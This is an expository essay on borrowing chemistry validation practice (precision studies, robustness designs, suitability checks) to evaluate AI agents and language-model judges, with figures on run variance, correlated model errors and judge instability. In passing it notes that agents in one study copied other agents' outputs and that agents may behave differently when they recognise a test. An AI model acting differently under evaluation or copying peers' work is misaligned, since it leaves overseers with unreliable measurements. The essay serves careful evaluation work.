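According to Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, most papers on agents report a score from one run per task. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points. Published improvements are often only two or three points. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's summary of the team's calculation, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

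No one has counted how many agent benchmarks give confidence intervals. The nearest figure comes from a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. That review ends in 2024 and covers few agents. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extract facts about fruit-fly genes from papers, lists five influential agent benchmarks that report scores without intervals or significance tests: SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld. It attributes the omission to the cost of long runs. It names two exceptions, BrowserGym, which reports uncertainties, and τ-bench, which measures how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts. *FlyAOC*'s own intervals show how much the score depends on which genes were included, but not how much it would change in a second run.

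If an agent has a 70% chance of succeeding at a task and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 97% of the time, but all three succeed only 34% of the time. The 97% is useful to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, while the 34% is closer to what a chemist means by precision. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that evaluators also report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in results that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. The 88% in the table of laboratories is the same statistic, with laboratories in place of tasks.

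### Why agreement between agents can mislead

Repeated runs can also agree because they all contain the same error. Laboratory C's results were close together and probably too low. Even a collaborative trial would not reveal an error that all the laboratories shared, such as one caused by using the same impure reference material.

A short formula shows how much repeated results are worth when their errors are correlated. If n results each have variance σ², and any two of them have error correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent results would reach the same variance with only

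n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the effective number of results. Ten agents with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent agents. A thousand of them would count as no more than 1.7, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

Several groups have measured how strongly language models' errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

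The most detailed measurement uses estimation questions, whose answers are numbers that people can only guess roughly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models. They split the errors much as the laboratory table does, into a part shared by all of a model's answers to a question and a part that varies from run to run. The shared part made up about 91% of the variance, so averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. All the models were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

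Stronger models have lower but still considerable correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including leading ones of mid-2026, on mixed questions and on a harder set. The formula gives these effective numbers:

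| Answers compared | Error correlation | Number of answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Estimates from different small models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Judgments about pairs of sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Mixed questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.38 | 15 | 2.4 |

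When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Some of the shared error may arise because the judges read ambiguous sentences the same way as each other but differently from the human majority, so the true correlation between their errors could be somewhat lower. The panel's vote scored 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

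Even these effective numbers may be too high, because an average correlation between pairs doesn't show how often all models fail together. In a larger test, Chen found that all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all miss only 2.1%. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 17, which would make every model appear to fail.

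All these measurements use short questions with known answers, and whole research projects may have a higher or lower correlation. The possible damage is easy to see in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, where an independent second check left only two or three of the 49 false findings. For two agents that each make an error at rate p, the chance that both make it is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

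With p = 5% and ρ = 0.4, this comes to 2.15% of the 980 false hypotheses, or about 21 false findings that would survive the check. If missed effects are correlated to the same degree, about 14 true findings would also survive. Only 40% of the confirmed findings would then be right, compared with 84% if the agents were independent.

Choosing a second model from another company may only slightly reduce the errors that both models make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly.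 That share also depends on how often each model errs on its own, so a more accurate second model may be a better choice than a more different one.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that another remedy, giving each attempt at a competition mathematics problem a different reasoning strategy, also did not work. Letting models discuss their answers may even make the results more misleading. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the differences within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so someone who saw only the final answers would have thought the result was very precise.

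Gorbett and colleagues suggest a partial check that needs no answer key. The evaluator asks both models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that a gene is more active in diseased tissue and that it is not. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error, whichever statement is true. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove at least 11% false. It can't catch two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. The evaluator still needs blanks and planted effects to find those errors.

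## Robustness: deliberate small changes to the procedure

A precision study shows how much results scatter, but often doesn't show which condition causes the scatter. To find out, chemists test the procedure's robustness by deliberately varying its settings. ICH's *Analytical Procedure Development* (2023) defines robustness as a procedure's capacity to meet its expected performance criteria during normal use. For the tablet assay, the settings include the shaking time, the acidity of the solvent, the flow rate and the column temperature. The laboratory also checks how long its solutions remain stable.

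ICH's previous guideline defined robustness as the capacity to "remain unaffected" by small changes. The current definition allows a change to affect the results as long as the procedure still meets its criteria. If a column 3 °C too warm lowers the mean recovery from 98.8% to 98.5%, the tablet assay is still robust, because its criterion is 98% to 102%.

Conditions also vary in a study of intermediate precision, but the laboratory lets them vary as they normally would. ICH describes these variations as random events. If the column temperature drifts by a degree over six days, any scatter this causes is mixed with the scatter from a new analyst or a second instrument. In a robustness test, the chemist sets the column to 27 °C and then to 33 °C, and can attribute the difference in results to temperature.

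In machine learning, "robustness" often means adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand changes that an opponent has chosen to cause an error. For example, an attacker may alter a few pixels so that a program mistakes one animal for another. A chemist instead tests changes that a careful laboratory might make by accident. The Kjeldahl test could have passed a robustness study and still failed to detect melamine, because slightly changing the temperature of the acid does not test what happens when a seller adds nitrogen to the milk.

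### Why the test comes before validation

Chemists originally ran robustness tests shortly before a trial between laboratories, to find factors that might spoil the trial. *Guidance for Robustness/Ruggedness Tests in Method Validation* (Vander Heyden, Nijhuis and colleagues, 2006) explains that a laboratory that found a problem at that stage had to redevelop a procedure after already spending much of its effort and money on it. Chemists therefore moved the test to the end of development or the very start of validation. ICH now expects most laboratories to do it during development and doesn't require them to repeat it later. *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests*, from the standards organisation ASTM, also places the test before any trial between laboratories.

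The order matters for AI agents too. If developers validate an agent, then find that its results depend on the wording of the prompt and rewrite the prompt, the validation data describe a procedure they no longer use.

### Seven factors in eight runs

With seven settings that can each take two values, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. The Youden–Steiner design uses only eight of them. The European Commission (2022) gives it in the consolidated text of a decision, since repealed, on testing food-producing animals for drug residues. A capital letter stands for the prescribed setting and a small letter for the changed one:

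| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| 2 | A | B | c | D | e | f | g |
| 3 | A | b | C | d | E | f | g |
| 4 | A | b | c | d | e | F | G |
| 5 | a | B | C | d | e | F | g |
| 6 | a | B | c | d | E | f | G |
| 7 | a | b | C | D | e | f | G |
| 8 | a | b | c | D | E | F | g |

If R₁ to R₈ are the results, the effect of factor A is the difference between two averages of four:

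effect of A = (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄)/4 − (R₅ + R₆ + R₇ + R₈)/4

For each of the other factors, the chemist subtracts the average of the four runs with the small letter from the average of the four with the capital. The design is balanced, so two of the four runs with A have B and two have b, and the same is true of the four runs with a. Any effect of B therefore cancels out when the chemist compares A with a.

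Each effect uses all eight results, which makes the design efficient. If a single result has a standard deviation of σ, each effect has a standard error of 0.71σ. If a chemist instead did one run at the prescribed settings and changed one factor in each of the other seven, each effect would have a standard error of 1.41σ. Reducing that to 0.71σ would take 32 runs.

The changes should be about as large as those that occur when another laboratory takes over the procedure. Vander Heyden and colleagues suggest changing each value by five times the uncertainty with which a laboratory can set it. A laboratory that can set a pH to within 0.02 would test 0.10 above and below the prescribed value. Factors such as the batch of the column have no such scale, and testing two columns gives information about only those two.

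### The same design for an agent

Suppose the gene-screening company plants increases in its healthy-tissue data, as in the accuracy test, but in 100 genes at once. It asks the agent to report every gene that differs, and counts how many of the 100 it finds. In the eight runs, the agent finds 92, 80, 88, 81, 79, 91, 78 and 91 genes. These results are invented, and they give the following effects:

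| Factor | Prescribed | Changed | Effect (genes found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prompt wording | Standard prompt | Paraphrase | +0.5 |
| B: model version | Current | Previous | +1.0 |
| C: random seed | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| D: statistics software | Current version | Next version | +0.5 |
| E: order of the data | As delivered | Shuffled rows | +11.0 |
| F: compute budget | $50 | $40 | +1.5 |
| G: self-review | On | Off | +1.0 |

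The agent finds 90.5 genes on average when the rows are in their original order and 79.5 when they are shuffled. The company can judge which effects exceed the noise with a method that Vander Heyden and colleagues recommend for small designs. The median size of the seven effects is 1.0, and 1.5 times the median gives a first estimate of the standard error. The company then sets aside any effect more than 2.5 times that estimate, here only the effect of data order, and recalculates the standard error from the other six as √(7.0/6), or 1.08. Multiplying this by 2.45, the value from Student's t-distribution for six effects, gives a limit of about 2.6 genes, which only the effect of data order exceeds.

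ICH's earlier guideline advises laboratories to control any condition that measurements are sensitive to, or to add a warning to the procedure. The company could therefore prescribe a fixed row order. But row order carries no biological information, so the company would do better to find out why the agent depends on it. The agent may, for instance, inspect only the first rows before deciding how to clean the data.

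The design cannot reveal interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose instead that data order has no influence, and that the agent finds 78 genes when the previous model works without self-review and 90 otherwise. Only runs 3 and 8 have this combination, and both use the original data order. The company would calculate an effect of +6 for the model version, +6 for self-review and −6 for data order, and would wrongly conclude that shuffling the rows helps.

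Vander Heyden and colleagues consider interactions between two factors negligible in a robustness test. That is reasonable for a small change in pH, but replacing the model or switching off self-review is a larger change. Eight more runs with every setting reversed would separate the effects of single factors from those of pairs. In the example, the harmful combination would then occur in two runs with shuffled data, and the false effect of data order would cancel out.

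The invented results also vary less than those of many real agents. If identical runs differed with a standard deviation of five genes, each effect would have a standard error of 3.5, and reducing it to 1 would take about 100 runs. Testing every combination of settings can take even more runs. Cui and Alexander used 480 for only three factors, though their data can also be used to look for interactions.

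### Robust agents and robust findings

An agent can pass this test and still report a fragile finding. Suppose the gene-screening agent always adjusts for age and never for smoking, however the company words the prompt. Its list of genes will be stable, but might change completely if someone adjusted for smoking as well. To test the finding, a researcher has to keep the data and the question fixed and vary the analysis.

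Social scientists call this multiverse analysis. A fork is a choice with at least two defensible options, such as whether to adjust for smoking, and a specification is one option chosen at every fork. Five forks with three options each make 3⁵ = 243 specifications. The researcher runs all of them, or a large selection, and reports how the result varies. A chemist varies each setting slightly around a prescribed value, whereas a fork usually has no prescribed option. Some forks also change the quantity under study, which in a laboratory would mean measuring a different analyte.

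Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, first examined which analysis choices agents make when nobody tells them what to do. They gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) ten years of trading data on a large US stock-market fund, about seven billion rows, and had each agent test six hypotheses about how the market had changed. They isolated the agents from each other because in trial runs some had found and copied others' outputs. The design follows a study with 164 human research teams, which took about 27 person-years. The version with agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

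The estimates are average changes per year. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the agents' estimates.

| Quantity | Median estimate | Interquartile range (percentage points) | Most influential fork | Share of variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
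| Realized spread (what traders who supply prices earn) | +4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure | 62% |

The 95% for trading volume arose because the question did not specify which volume to measure. Agents that counted dollars found an increase of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a decrease of 4.6%. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25. Both answers can be right, since the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares falls if the price goes up. An analytical target profile would have specified the measure in advance. On market efficiency and the realized spread, no single fork explained more than 17%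 of the variance, so a better question might help much less there.

Gao and Xiao then let the agents revise their work after written reviews from other AI agents. On average 42% changed a measure, but the changes went in no particular direction, and the spread stayed almost the same. Next, they showed each agent the five top-rated reports. This reduced the spread by 80% to 99% within the groups of measures on which agents converged, but mostly because agents imitated the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao tested only one round of review with simple prompts, so a better review process might have a larger effect.

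Some choices did not vary. All 150 agents fitted a straight trend line by ordinary least squares. Of the human teams, 58% had used relative changes from one period to the next, but none of the agents did. The instructions may have encouraged a trend line. The choice of AI model also matters. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 of them counted shares, and the interquartile range for trading volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7. Someone who had used only Codex would have thought the answer fairly robust.

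### An audit of ten published papers

So many agents found the same forks that Gao and Xiao replaced the large group with a small team for their main study, which audited ten papers from a leading management journal. One agent reproduces the paper's main result from its published data and code. Another lists the forks, and a third decides which options are valid. A fourth writes a program that runs the specifications, and a fifth checks the program. The audit costs between $28 and $96 per paper.

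The agents reproduced the main results of all ten papers. They then ran 1,755 specifications and counted how many gave an effect in the published direction, and how many of those were also statistically significant (p < 0.05). Papers D and F each have two results:

| Paper | Specifications | Published direction | Published direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
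| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| F, main evidence | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| F, secondary evidence | 74 | 68% | 20% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

The effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. In paper A, significance depended mostly on how the outcome was defined. With the published definition, 58% of the specifications were significant, compared with 2% under an alternative definition. The validating agent also rejected the paper's set of control variables, because some were measured after the policy change and might have been affected by it. Without those controls, the typical effect was half the published size.

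Paper C studies a measure that took effect region by region, but its calculation treats smaller units within a region as independent evidence. Because other events in a region affect all its units, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent units would, just as ten agents with correlated errors provide less than ten independent agents. When the agents calculated the uncertainty by region, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150.

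A result can survive many changes to the analysis and still be wrong. Paper J looks fairly robust, with 47% of its specifications significant, but 90 of the 91 significant ones also show an "effect" before the event that supposedly caused it. Testing for an effect before the event is a kind of blank, and the finding failed it.

Five of the ten papers explicitly claimed a robustness that their own data did not support. One stated that calculating the uncertainty at the level of assignment made no difference, but every main result lost its significance when the agents did so. These numbers are weak evidence about published research in general, because the sample is small and Gao and Xiao drew only five of the papers at random.

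### Do the specifications deserve a vote?

Percentages like these are a poor test of a finding if many of the specifications they average over are badly designed. A true effect can disappear in a bad analysis, so a critic could make any finding look fragile by adding enough of them.

Gao and Xiao reply that their agents screen the options before there are any estimates from the alternatives. A valid option must be theoretically justified, statistically sound and not a duplicate of another. Of 1,857 options, the validating agents rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. They excluded the invalid options and flagged any questionable ones they kept. They also chose the significance test in advance, much as a laboratory fixes its acceptance criteria before a validation study.

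Screening analyses in advance prevents an agent from discarding one because of its result, but the agent may still misjudge which analyses are valid. Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model repeat the whole audit without seeing the first one. The two audits agreed on 66% of the options that appeared in both, and on the overall verdict for six of the ten papers. For paper H, the second model chose a different significance test, and 38% of its specifications were significant, compared with none in the first audit. Experts also disagree about such tests, so the percentages depend partly on judgments that screening cannot settle.

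A low percentage can also come from a small study, because a real effect that the data can barely detect will be statistically insignificant in many sound specifications. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that they do not know how often their method raises a false alarm. To find out, they would need to run it on findings already known to be robust, on data with no effect and on analyses with deliberate flaws.

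### Choices that fixed lists miss

A multiverse analysis covers only the forks that someone thought of. For paper I, the first audit adjusted for differing trends between groups throughout, and 10% of its specifications were significant. The second model never proposed this adjustment, and the share rose to 46%. In every such case that Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out a fork made the finding look more robust. They recommend combining proposals from several models.

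Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) argue in *ForkSCOPE* that researchers should not start from a list. Bertran and colleagues had sorted AI analysts' choices into fixed categories, but about a third of 1,120 choices did not fit any of them. When 73 human teams tested one hypothesis about social policy, the choices the organisers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results.

ForkSCOPE builds the list from the analyses. A language model reads the code and report of each run, extracts every decision, and links each one to the lines of code that carry it out. It gives the same label to equivalent decisions that are worded differently, then groups alternative answers to the same question into a fork. A person resolves the doubtful cases. Because the system compares the code with the report, it also finds silent decisions, which an agent made in its code but did not mention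 in its report. The display for reviewers does not show how any single option changes the outcome, so they have to judge the options on their merits.

The method can find a fork only if at least two runs took different branches. If Balaji and colleagues had applied it to Gao and Xiao's 150 agents, it would have recorded that every agent used a straight trend line, and someone who knew the human studies would have had to point out the alternative.

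## System suitability: checking the instrument before each use and after each change

Laboratories test robustness and validate a procedure before routine work begins. A column that separated the drug from its breakdown products in March may no longer do so in September, after several hundred injections. The laboratory therefore runs a system suitability test, a short check with a known solution, each time it uses the procedure.

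### Checks on a chromatograph

Pharmacopoeias, the official collections of standards for medicines, set criteria for these checks. The Pharmacopoeial Discussion Group's *G-20 Chromatography* (2021) records that the European, Japanese and US pharmacopoeias agreed on a common chapter in September 2021. It took effect in the US as chapter 621 on 1 December 2022, according to USP's *Notice of Adoption of Harmonized Standard* (2021). The criteria below come from *2.00 Chromatography*, an English draft from the Japanese regulator, PMDA.

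Before running the tablet assay, the analyst might inject a solution of the drug and its most troublesome breakdown product. The resolution between the two peaks is

R = 1.18 × (t₂ − t₁) / (w₁ + w₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the times at which the substances leave the column, and w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the peaks at half their height. Suppose the breakdown product leaves after 5.4 minutes and the drug after 6.0, with widths of 0.15 and 0.17 minutes. The resolution is 2.2, and anything from 1.5 upwards counts as complete separation. On a worn column, the peaks might appear at the same times but have widths of 0.25 and 0.27 minutes. The resolution would then be only 1.4, and the two peaks would begin to overlap.

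The analyst also checks the shape of the drug's peak, because a long tail makes it hard to decide where the peak ends and therefore how large its area is. The symmetry factor is the peak's full width near its base divided by twice the width of its front part. It is 1 for a symmetrical peak, and the pharmacopoeias normally require a value between 0.8 and 1.8.

The analyst then injects one reference solution several times. For an assay of a pure drug with an upper content limit of 102%, the peak areas may have a relative standard deviation of at most 0.85% over six injections, but only 0.41% over three. The limit is stricter for fewer injections because the formula behind it keeps the 90% confidence interval of the average area within about ±0.7%, however many injections the analyst makes.

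If a check fails, the laboratory must not report results. The pharmacopoeias accept a sample analysis only if the laboratory has shown that the system is suitable, and the system must meet the criteria throughout the run. USP's *621 Chromatography*, an older version of the US chapter, treats the equipment, electronics, operations and samples as one system that the laboratory can test as a whole, so the analyst can stop without knowing which part has failed. The chapter also forbids adjusting the settings to compensate for a failing column.

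### Control samples and control charts

Many laboratories also place quality-control samples among the real ones. For the tablet assay, these could be portions of a well-studied batch that go through every step, including grinding and filtering. An analyst who doesn't know which samples are controls can't give them special care. The laboratory plots the results in order on a control chart, which has a line at the long-run average and limits on either side.

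Suppose the control sample averages 98.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6. The usual warning limits, two standard deviations from the average, are 97.6% and 100.0%. The action limits, at three standard deviations, are 97.0% and 100.6%. If the results follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside the action limits by chance.

These limits are slow to reveal a small shift. If the procedure starts to read 0.6 points low, each result has only a 2% chance of falling below the lower action limit, so it takes 44 results on average to trigger an alarm. Laboratories therefore also look for runs, such as eight results in a row on the same side of the average. The chance that a given eight results form such a run is less than 1% when the procedure hasn't shifted, and about 25% after a shift of this size.

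In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool whose error showed up only in such a series. The tool rated the seriousness of incidents in drug manufacturing. Quality staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that no incident at one packaging site had been rated high-risk, although some should have been. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile", which were missing from the packaging site's reports.

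### Revalidation after a change

A suitability test can miss the harm done by a change. If the manufacturer changes how it synthesises the drug, a new impurity may appear that the suitability solution doesn't contain. The test would still pass if the new impurity's peak overlapped the drug's, because the old peaks would still separate well. The laboratory would then have to repeat the specificity tests, but ICH lets it leave out others, such as the precision study, if it can justify doing so on scientific and risk grounds. When another laboratory takes over the procedure, ICH expects revalidation there, a comparison on representative samples, or a justification for doing neither.

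The pharmacopoeias have set limits for some changes. A laboratory may change the length of the column and the size of its particles if the ratio of length to particle size stays between 25% below and 50% above the prescribed value. For example, it could replace a 150 mm column of 5 µm particles with a 50 mm column of 1.7 µm particles. Judging by USP's figures, this would cut the running time by about nine-tenths. The system would still have to pass the suitability test, and the laboratory might have to verify any characteristic the change could affect. Changing the chemical coating of the particles requires revalidation, and so does any further adjustment to a procedure the laboratory has already adjusted.

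### A language-model judge held to fixed limits

A language-model judge is also a measuring instrument, but few evaluators have tested one against limits they set beforehand. Zhu and Zhang (2026) did so in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* because they needed a judge for a separate study of whether a model can predict from a partial solution if the final answer will be right. The judge failed their stability tests in two campaigns, so they never reached that question.

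In the main run of the first campaign, a model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, a Qwen model at temperature 0, saw a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of a solution's steps and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session. The median change in probability was 0.007, within the limit of 0.03. But the order of the four solutions often changed. Zhu and Zhang had required a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the original and repeated orders, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation, and they got 0.400.

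In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 byte-identical requests. Only 78 returned exactly the same ranking, short of the 99 that Zhu and Zhang had required. Most of the changes were small. The top solution stayed the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out switching to one of these more favourable measures after seeing the data.

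Zhu and Zhang logged 52,988 request attempts across the two campaigns, of which 52,574 received a response. The sample sizes are much smaller, with 31 groups of four solutions for the ranking result and 100 pairs of rankings for the replay result. In both decisive runs, every request got a valid reply and the recorded metadata stayed constant, so someone auditing only the logs would have found nothing wrong.

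Follow-up tests with the same 100 requests compared days, providers and server loads:

| Comparison | Rankings repeated exactly |
|---|---|
| Two rounds on the same day | 80.5% |
| Two rounds on different days | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek, same day | 87.9% |
| OpenAI, same day | 85.0% |
| Qwen, same day | 77.5% |
| Mistral, same day | 74.0% |
| Zhu and Zhang's own server, quiet | 98.7% |
| Zhu and Zhang's own server, busy | 89.3% |

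The overnight wait therefore explains almost none of the disagreement. A repeat over five more days gave 81.5% agreement within days and 81.0% between days, although agreement was only 78% on the least stable day.

Server load is a more likely cause. Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the computer rounds numbers. A small rounding difference can change which word the model picks. Zhu and Zhang's own server ran an openly available model with software meant to prevent this, but disagreement still rose from 1.3% of valid rankings when the server was quiet to 10.8% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. As they point out, this shows that load can cause as much instability as they saw with the commercial providers, but not that load caused it there.

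They also limit their conclusions in other ways. The explanation of the first failure comes from one family of models, one kind of arithmetic problem and one prompt. The comparison of providers concerns stability, not the quality of the judgments. They do not conclude that language-model judges are unusable.

### Measuring the noise before setting the limit

In about 84% of the first campaign's problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The smallest gap between two neighbouring probabilities was typically 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 20 million times smaller than the typical change between repeated readings. In a chemist's terms, the differences were far below the detection limit. More readings would hardly have helped, since the judge failed the ranking test in all 500 trials of a simulated design with 748,000 calls.

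Zhu and Zhang recommend first measuring the noise and the gaps in a pilot study. The evaluator then simulates how often a healthy instrument and a degraded one would pass, and adopts the limit only if the healthy one passes at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%. They estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their calls would have shown that both of their limits were unattainable.

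Swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8. If there are no ties, a median of 0.90 therefore requires at least 16 of the 31 groups to repeat their order exactly. Four solutions in random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of repeating it.

The replay limit allowed one changed ranking in 100. If the requests are independent, a judge that repeats 80.5% of its rankings would pass about once in 100 million tests. The most stable provider would pass about once in 27,000 tests, and the quiet private server would pass 63% of the time. A judge would need to repeat about 99.5% of its rankings to pass 90% of the time.

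The limit could not show whether the judge had deteriorated, because a judge in its normal state would also have failed. Zhu and Zhang go further and conclude that a limit on an unmeasured quantity "tests nothing". That seems too strong, because an analytical target profile starts from what the decision requires rather than what the instrument can do. If a study needed 99 of 100 full rankings to repeat, the failure would correctly show that the judge was unfit for that study.

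Many studies need less, and Zhu and Zhang advise evaluators to test only what the conclusion depends on. A study that uses only the top solution doesn't need the other nine in a stable order. One that needs the full ranking can combine the rankings from several calls. In their simulation, two independent rankings that each combined five calls matched exactly 98% of the time. With nine calls each, they matched 99.9% of the time.

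### A suitability test for an agent and its judge

In the invented accuracy study, the agent found a planted increase of 40% in 19 of 20 runs. The gene-screening company could keep planting such increases in its healthy-tissue data and hide these known-answer tasks among real ones. The tasks should look like ordinary work, since an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. The company should also retire each task after use, so that its answer can't end up in the agent's notes or in training data.

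Suppose the company wants to notice if the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 80%. It runs n tasks and accepts up to c failures. If the success rate is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of passing is the sum, for k from 0 to c, of

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × (1 − p)ᵏ × pⁿ⁻ᵏ

This gives the following error rates:

| Tasks | Failures allowed | Agent at 95% fails the test | Agent at 80% passes the test |
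|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8.6% | 37.6% |
| 20 | 2 | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| 32 | 3 | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| 57 | 7 | 0.7% | 9.3% |

The smallest test that meets Zhu and Zhang's criterion has 32 tasks. A ten-task test would miss the fall more than a third of the time. The company can stop the test as soon as the agent fails a fourth task, which an agent with an 80% success rate does after 20 tasks on average. It should then report nothing more from the agent until it has found the cause, and hold back the results since the last passed test because it can't tell when the fall began.

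The judge needs its own test tasks, which should include both sound reports and reports with a planted flaw, because a judge that approved everything would score perfectly on the sound ones. In a similar test, Zhu and Zhang had a judge rank sets of one correct solution and nine flawed ones. Depending on the size of the error, their judge placed the correct solution above a flawed one in 76% to 99% of comparisons. The type of error mattered more than its size. For one group of large off-by-one errors, the judge preferred the correct solution only a third of the time. A company should therefore plant several types of flaw and count the judge's errors separately for each.

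| On a chromatograph | For the agent and judge | Reporting stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Known solution | Data with a planted effect | The agent misses too many effects |
| Blank | Data with nothing planted | The agent reports too many findings |
| Resolution | Flawed reports among sound ones | The judge rejects too many sound reports or passes too many flawed ones |
| Repeat injections | Old reports judged again | More verdicts change than in the pilot study |

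False alarms add up across these checks. The first three rows involve four counts, because the judge can err in two ways. With 32 tasks per count and a normal success rate of 95% on each, a healthy system would fail at least one count about 26% of the time. With 57 tasks per count, this falls to about 3%, but the company then needs 228 tasks in total.

The tasks therefore have to be quick and easy to run, as PMDA also advises for laboratories' suitability checks. But short tasks may not reveal a decline that affects only long projects, so the company would still need to repeat some full-length validation tasks from time to time.

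### Models that change behind a fixed name

A laboratory knows when it has changed a column, but a company that rents a model may not know when the provider has changed something. The provider can redirect an undated model name to a newer version. A dated name is safer because the weights stay fixed, but Zhu and Zhang cite a warning in Anthropic's documentation that behaviour can still differ slightly as the servers change.

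Some providers return a fingerprint, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced the reply. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in one day. Rankings with the same fingerprint agreed 85.4% of the time, slightly less than the 88.4% for rankings with different fingerprints. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but about 12% of its rankings did. In four instances, a provider also handled a setting or field differently from what its documentation described.

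Change control therefore can't rely on notices from the provider. A company should use a dated version where one exists and log the model name returned with each reply. It should also send a fixed set of requests at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones. The alarm limit has to allow for normal noise. In Zhu and Zhang's first two days of follow-up tests, agreement between same-day rounds ranged from 73% to 83% with no known change, so an alarm would have sounded often if set at 80% but never at 70%. This check misses any update whose effects are smaller than the noise, so the company needs the known-answer tasks as well.

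For changes it makes itself, the company can follow the pharmacopoeias' model and agree on the response in advance. In the invented robustness test, paraphrasing the prompt changed the count by only half a gene, so a similar paraphrase might need just a suitability test. A new model could affect every performance characteristic, so it would need full revalidation against the same target profile. In VITAL, the framework by Burugupalli and colleagues, the risk profile also determines what triggers revalidation.

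### Annex 22 and models that vary

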